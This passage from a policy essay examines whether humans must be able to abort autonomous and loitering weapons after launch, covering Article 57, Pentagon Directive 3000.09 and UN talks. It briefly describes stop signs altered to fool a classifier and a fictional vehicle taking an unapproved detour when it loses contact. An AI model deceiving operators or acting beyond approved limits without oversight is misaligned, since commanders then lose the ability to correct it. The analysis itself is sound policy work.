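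Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a deliberately limited design, in which the weapon would refuse an order to attack if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender. It would never choose targets itself. They contrast this with the much more ambitious "ethical governor" of the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the governor as a separate module that first checks a proposed attack against a set of prohibitions, then looks for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position likely to destroy the target with the least damage to anything else. Galliott and Scholz think the amount of interpretation this requires could introduce fatal errors.

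An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is illegal, and that the weapon would react only to a symbol that planners had not considered and dismissed. Someone could also alter an image in ways people overlook. In one experiment, marks resembling wear made a classifier read every stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. When other researchers used software that first had to find the sign in the picture, it recognised every sign. Galliott and Scholz attribute the original result partly to how its experimenters cropped the pictures by hand, but they still want tests under realistic conditions.

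Their proposal would prevent some terrible mistakes, such as bombing a marked hospital, but it would not help the farm workers, who carry no symbol and have no reason to surrender. A broader detector would catch more cases but also cause more false aborts. Suppose 5 attacks in 100 would hit civilians, and the detector detects 80 percent of them but also stops 10 percent of the valid attacks. It would stop 4 wrong attacks and about 9.5 valid ones, so about 70 percent of its aborts would be mistakes.

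Those error rates are invented, and a single real figure might not be much more informative. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure. The same objection applies to claims that a detector is reliable, since one that works well on a desert road may do badly in a market.

### The case for deciding before launch

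Horowitz thinks the decision that matters comes before a weapon attacks. He would drop the terms "in, on or out of the loop" because they wrongly suggest that humans supervise weapons continuously, which is not true of many conventional weapons. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, for instance, but a commander still answers for firing it. In his example of a missile that nobody can overrule, one person authorises force and another launches the missile, as with radar-guided missiles today. The only difference, he writes, is that the part that finds the target is smarter.

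He thinks autonomous weapons suit a "cleaner" battlefield, with ships or aircraft as targets, better than a crowded one. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight and a narrower mission.

Adam Hepworth and colleagues criticise the demand for constant human control more directly in their 2026 paper *Meaningful human command*. The paper shares its main title with the 2023 paper on advance control directives but builds on mission command, a long-established way of leading troops in which a commander explains an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risks, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They want commanders to direct machines the same way. They argue that constant supervision requires radio links that an enemy can attack, and that waiting for people gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful.

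They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a concealed route and tells the vehicle to report back if a change would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour because its orders put the soldier's life first, and the commander approves once contact returns.

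Heller argues for the same position on psychological grounds. People who program and activate a weapon do so in "the cooler moments before combat begins", when they can deliberate, consult others and check the weapon's record. Someone supervising an attack has to rely on quick, intuitive judgement, which is more prone to bias. Heller would therefore have people certify beforehand that the weapon can do its task at least as well as soldiers, instead of controlling it during the attack.

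*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) adds that an unsupervised weapon may still carry out its user's will, and so remain under meaningful human control. A Just Security article similarly treats control as a series of human judgements throughout a system's life.

### When the facts change after launch

Careful preparation reduces the number of attacks that need stopping, but it can't account for what happens afterwards. While a munition circles for half an hour, someone could walk 2.5 km to the target truck. The people who programmed the munition could not have known who would be standing there, however calm, rested and well informed they were.

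The story of the wounded soldier also depends on the vehicle staying in contact after it departs. It sends regular updates, and the commander acknowledges a change of speed. Hepworth and colleagues list communication among the main requirements for their approach. Carrying on without an answer makes sense for a vehicle trying to save someone's life, but a munition that does so may kill people the commander never meant to attack.

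Heller's doubts about human judgement are strongest when a person has to choose or confirm a target in seconds. Aborting when in doubt is less demanding. A biased or tired operator may still miss a reason to stop, but removing the abort button would not help anyone else notice that reason.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want human commanders to keep the ability to "intervene, redirect or terminate action" and to get warnings early enough to respond before the consequences occur. They admit that involving humans may cause delay but think it allows more careful judgement. Their proposal is much better suited to the uncrewed fighter before it fires, when the supervisor has 18 seconds to spare, than to the last five seconds of a dive.

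JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross have also called for "timely intervention and deactivation". Readers of the US policy that Horowitz helped revise disagree about what it means. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* takes the policy to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override when necessary.

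The value of recall depends on how long a weapon flies after the last human decision and on who could enter the area in that time. Little is likely to change in the 40 seconds before a missile reaches a correctly identified bomber over open sea, but much could change while a munition circles over a town for half an hour. Most of that half hour comes before the dive, when recall is easiest.

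## What laws and military rules require

The law of war requires an attacker to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether it also requires anyone to build weapons that a person can call off. US military policy calls for several kinds of stop function but sets no time limit for any of them. A recent proposal to Congress would give human operators at least five seconds to decide.

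### The duty to call off an attack

The main legal rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not, although the US accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Under Article 57, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

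If the truck in the running example carries only tools and the men are farm workers, there is no military target and the operator must stop the attack. If soldiers have hidden a launcher under the tarpaulin, the truck is a lawful target, but the operator has to weigh the value of destroying the launcher against the lives of the men beside it. Making that judgement takes longer than recognising a spade, and when the operator took five seconds, the ten-second dive left only two seconds to spare.

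The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon's law of war manual rejected this presumption until a 2023 revision adopted something close to it. The presumption supports a rule that doubt is enough reason to stop an attack, at least when the men are the target. It doesn't settle how many bystander deaths destroying a launcher would justify.

Article 57 sets no time limit for cancelling an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel covers only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly asks each side to do everything feasible to cancel, in its study of customary law (unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty). An operator who presses the abort button too late for the munition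 to turn away has therefore probably not broken this rule.

### Whether a weapon must have a stop command

Armies have lawfully fired artillery shells, which nobody can recall, for as long as Article 57 has existed. On one reading, then, the article requires people to use whatever means they have of stopping an attack, but does not require them to have any.

This reading rewards ignorance. If a commander launches a munition that sends back no picture, nothing about the target can become apparent afterwards, so the duty to cancel never arises. Other parts of Article 57 limit this loophole by requiring attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons. A commander with two suitable munitions would struggle to justify using the one without a working abort on a street where people come and go. Feasibility depends partly on military circumstances,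 so a shortage of munitions or heavy jamming might justify that choice.

The more persuasive view seems to be that Article 57 does not ban weapons without a stop command, but makes them harder to justify the more people could enter the area and the longer the weapon flies after the last check, because the situation has more time to change. A commander can reduce this risk by limiting the weapon's flight time and area before launch.

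In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including a ban on unpredictable ones and those that target people. For the rest, it asked for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. This request suggests that existing law does not clearly require a stop command.

A few older treaties set time limits for making a weapon harmless. Under a Hague convention of 1907, a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. Under a 1996 protocol on mines, at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

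These mechanisms work without a command, so an enemy cannot defeat them by jamming a radio. They are much like a permission to attack that expires unless the operator renews it. An hour would be far too long for a diving munition, but states have agreed in treaties to put a time limit on a weapon that nobody controls any more.

### What the Pentagon asks of its weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The armed forces have to follow the directive, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress because it is an internal order.

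The directive's best-known requirement is that people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. The standard does not require constant control, so a commander could satisfy it by exercising all the judgement before launch, when Horowitz thinks the important decision should be made.

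Other provisions deal more directly with stopping a weapon, though none gives a number of seconds.

| Provision | What it asks for | What triggers the stop | Would it help the men at the truck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon ends the attack or gets more input from its operator | The weapon can't finish within the intended time, area or other limits | Only if the absence of bystanders is one of the limits and the weapon can check it |
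| Controls | Clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off | The operator's decision | Yes, if the procedure works during a dive, which the directive does not specify |
| "Governable" AI | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Unintended behaviour | Doubtful, since the munition is attacking the target its operator selected |
| Definition of an operator-supervised weapon | The operator can intervene and end an engagement | The operator's decision, including after a failure | No, because the munition belongs to a different category |

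The first provision relies on the weapon to stop itself, which suits a munition that has drifted out of its area or searched for too long, but not one that is exactly where the commander wanted it when farm workers get out of the truck or a ceasefire begins. The directive requires only "sufficient confidence", based on testing, training and doctrine, that a weapon will stay within its limits.

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closest to setting a deadline for intervention. It requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." That makes sense for an air-defence gun, because the operator can stop it after a bad first burst and prevent the next. A loitering munition has only one warhead, so the operator has to stop it before it detonates.

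But under the directive, the munition in the example is semi-autonomous rather than operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets an operator has selected. The category expressly includes weapons that steer themselves onto a selected target and "fire and forget" missiles, which may be impossible to recall. The definition requires a human to choose the target, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to change that choice.

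A weapon's category also affects whether senior officials must review it. Three officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they check that the weapon is designed to end an attack or ask its operator for input when it cannot stay within its limits. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons if the military need is urgent.

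Classifying a munition as semi-autonomous can thus exempt it from the review, even though it will hit its target unless someone stops it in the last seconds of its flight. It must still meet the directive's general standards for testing, controls and human judgement.

Testing requirements continue after a weapon enters service. When its software changes, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, and the Pentagon's head of operational testing can order separate tests of each new operating state. An abort function should count as a critical safety feature. Such tests could also show whether an update makes it too easy for the weapon to regain permission to attack, the problem Oktenli's recovery rule addresses.

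### The missing rule for lost links

The 2012 version of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from responding to lost communications by choosing and attacking targets that no authorised operator had selected. The 2023 version has no such clause. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only in its definition of "failure", as possible causes.

The omission may make little difference to how a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to behave, because by definition it should attack only targets that an operator has selected. Even the 2012 rule allowed a munition to finish an attack on such a target, so neither version would have required the munition to pull out of its dive when the link failed.

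Designers therefore have considerable freedom to decide what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. A munition may hold, return, break off when permission expires or continue its attack, provided it stays within the commander's limits. The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a commander could argue against breaking off every attack under jamming.

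In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths and continue after losing the signal. Operators could not have called off a drone that was out of contact.

### A revision due in September 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September.

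The memorandum requires the AI systems that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed." It contains no rule on recalling weapons, and corrective action could mean an abort within a second or a software update a month later. The memorandum also seeks to prevent any company from being able to disable an AI system that troops depend on. That would presumably rule out a remote off switch controlled by the maker, so the armed forces would have to be able to stop a weapon themselves.

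The speed of the revision worried some in Congress. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

Just Security asked for clearer definitions instead of a complete rewrite. One of its examples is a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

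The 2023 text treats a particular formation of tanks as a valid target group, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The drones therefore wouldn't count as semi-autonomous if they were free to attack any tank of the right type. The text does not settle whether a formation that has scattered is still the group the commander approved. If the swarm still had a communications link, an abort or a request for fresh approval would resolve the doubt.

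A policy revision could change how much control people have over weapons without any change to the weapons. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed with an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator nevertheless made the final decision on each attack. If only policy and procedure keep the operator in the loop, a new policy may be enough to remove the need for the operator's approval.

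It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version of the directive. A law from December 2023 requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but the notice need not be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's plans at the start of December but does not mention a revised directive. The 2023 version remains the policy until another replaces it.

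### New commands and old guidelines

The Pentagon has published a clearer timetable for fielding drones than for revising the rules that govern them. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. Vincent reports that its mission is to build uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and that it should begin limited operations by October 2027.

Congress has been considering a similar organisation in the defence authorisation bill for 2027. The Senate committee's version would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget and the authority to conduct operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Only the Senate version included the provision, and in the autumn it was still uncertain whether the final bill would. The provision covers organisation and buying, and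 sets no standard for human judgement. If it passed, the command responsible for getting drones into service could also test whether their abort functions work.

Another legislative provision would require the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, according to a summary by ETO, a research project that tracks AI policy. The notice would describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver was expected to last. Congress would learn of the waiver after the Pentagon had granted it, and the provision would not limit what the Pentagon could waive.

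Written guidance may not always reach the people who build military AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 military AI projects about the 2021 guidelines. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The Pentagon office that promotes the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

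Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage or were not weapons. The guidelines are weaker than the directive because they come from a memo. Still, monitoring matters for recall, because an army that does not record late or failed aborts cannot learn how often they happen.

### Why the United Nations has no agreed stop rule

States agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has led the talks since 2017. Every decision needs consensus, so one state can block a text.

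The group's agreed 2023 report suggests that states, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its operators. These measures do not include a way to stop a weapon after launch. Later drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as open to interpretation as the American wording. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the draft.

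More than 120 states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Most favour banning some of these weapons and regulating the others. The UN Secretary-General asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

The United States holds that existing law is sufficient and has preferred voluntary commitments. It also prefers the word "judgment" to "control", because a commander can exercise judgment before launch, while control may imply continuous supervision. Russia also opposes a treaty and wants each state to decide how to control its own weapons, but its papers for the talks have listed prompt intervention and deactivation among the possible methods of control. Governments can therefore agree that a stop command is useful but disagree about whether a treaty should require it.

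The wider UN membership has voted for action by large majorities. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against. A year later the United States also voted against another such resolution. The resolutions aren't binding. The expert group's mandate led up to a review conference in November 2026, which again required consensus, so either country could block a decision. Any new protocol to the convention would bind only the states that accepted it.

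Disagreement over definitions has also held back the talks, according to Just Security. A munition that a person aims but nobody can recall may fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. A rule on stopping weapons would protect more people if it depended on how long a weapon flies after the last human decision rather than on what its makers call it.

### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

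The delay would matter little for a loitering munition, which can keep circling. A vehicle at 40 km/h moves about 56 metres in five seconds, and the munition can usually follow it. An incoming missile at 1,500 metres per second covers 7.5 km in that time, so the exemption for defensive systems makes sense. However, the main historical evidence for the proposal is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Patriot is a defensive system that would probably be exempt.

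ARI bases the five-second figure on research into situation awareness. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a scene and gain little after about seven, a range with five seconds at its midpoint. The proposal cites the motorway experiment by Lu and colleagues and a 2011 Canadian study of aids for telling friend from foe to support the general point that people need a minimum time, but it does not show how either study leads to the figures of three and seven.

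The motorway experiment supports allowing more than five seconds, because viewers' understanding of the scene was still improving well after that point. The viewers also marked their answers after the clip had ended, whereas an operator has to watch, decide and press the button within the five seconds, and the delay in the link takes up some of that time.

In the Dutch simulator experiment, even drivers with six seconds' notice missed about half the hidden hazards, which also gives little reason for confidence that five seconds is enough to recognise civilians in a drone's video. The comparison is only rough, because spotting hazards on a road is a different task.

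The proposal is also hard to reconcile with ARI's own account of the Patriot cases. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot understand and override a recommendation in time, which would make five seconds useless. It presents the five seconds as a minimum that makes judgement possible, and acknowledges that operators also need training and clear displays. On that more modest claim, a short guaranteed delay is better than none, because nobody can review a target in half a second.

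A minimum decision time would help most if the men were already standing beside the truck when the munition proposed its attack, and much less if they got out later. Suppose the operator has five seconds to decide before a ten-second dive begins, and the spades become recognisable halfway through the dive. The operator would then have only three seconds before the munition had to pull out, even though the rule had been followed in full.

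The law would also need to define when the five seconds begin. If they begin when the software detects a target, delayed video or a queue of other targets could use them up before the operator looks. Starting them when the picture appears on the operator's screen would exclude the video delay, but an operator supervising several drones might still be looking at another drone's picture.

Finally, the law would have to state what happens if the operator doesn't respond. ARI wants human approval to be the normal procedure, so under its rule the weapon should not attack without a response. If the wording required only a delay, a weapon could wait five seconds with nobody watching and then fire.
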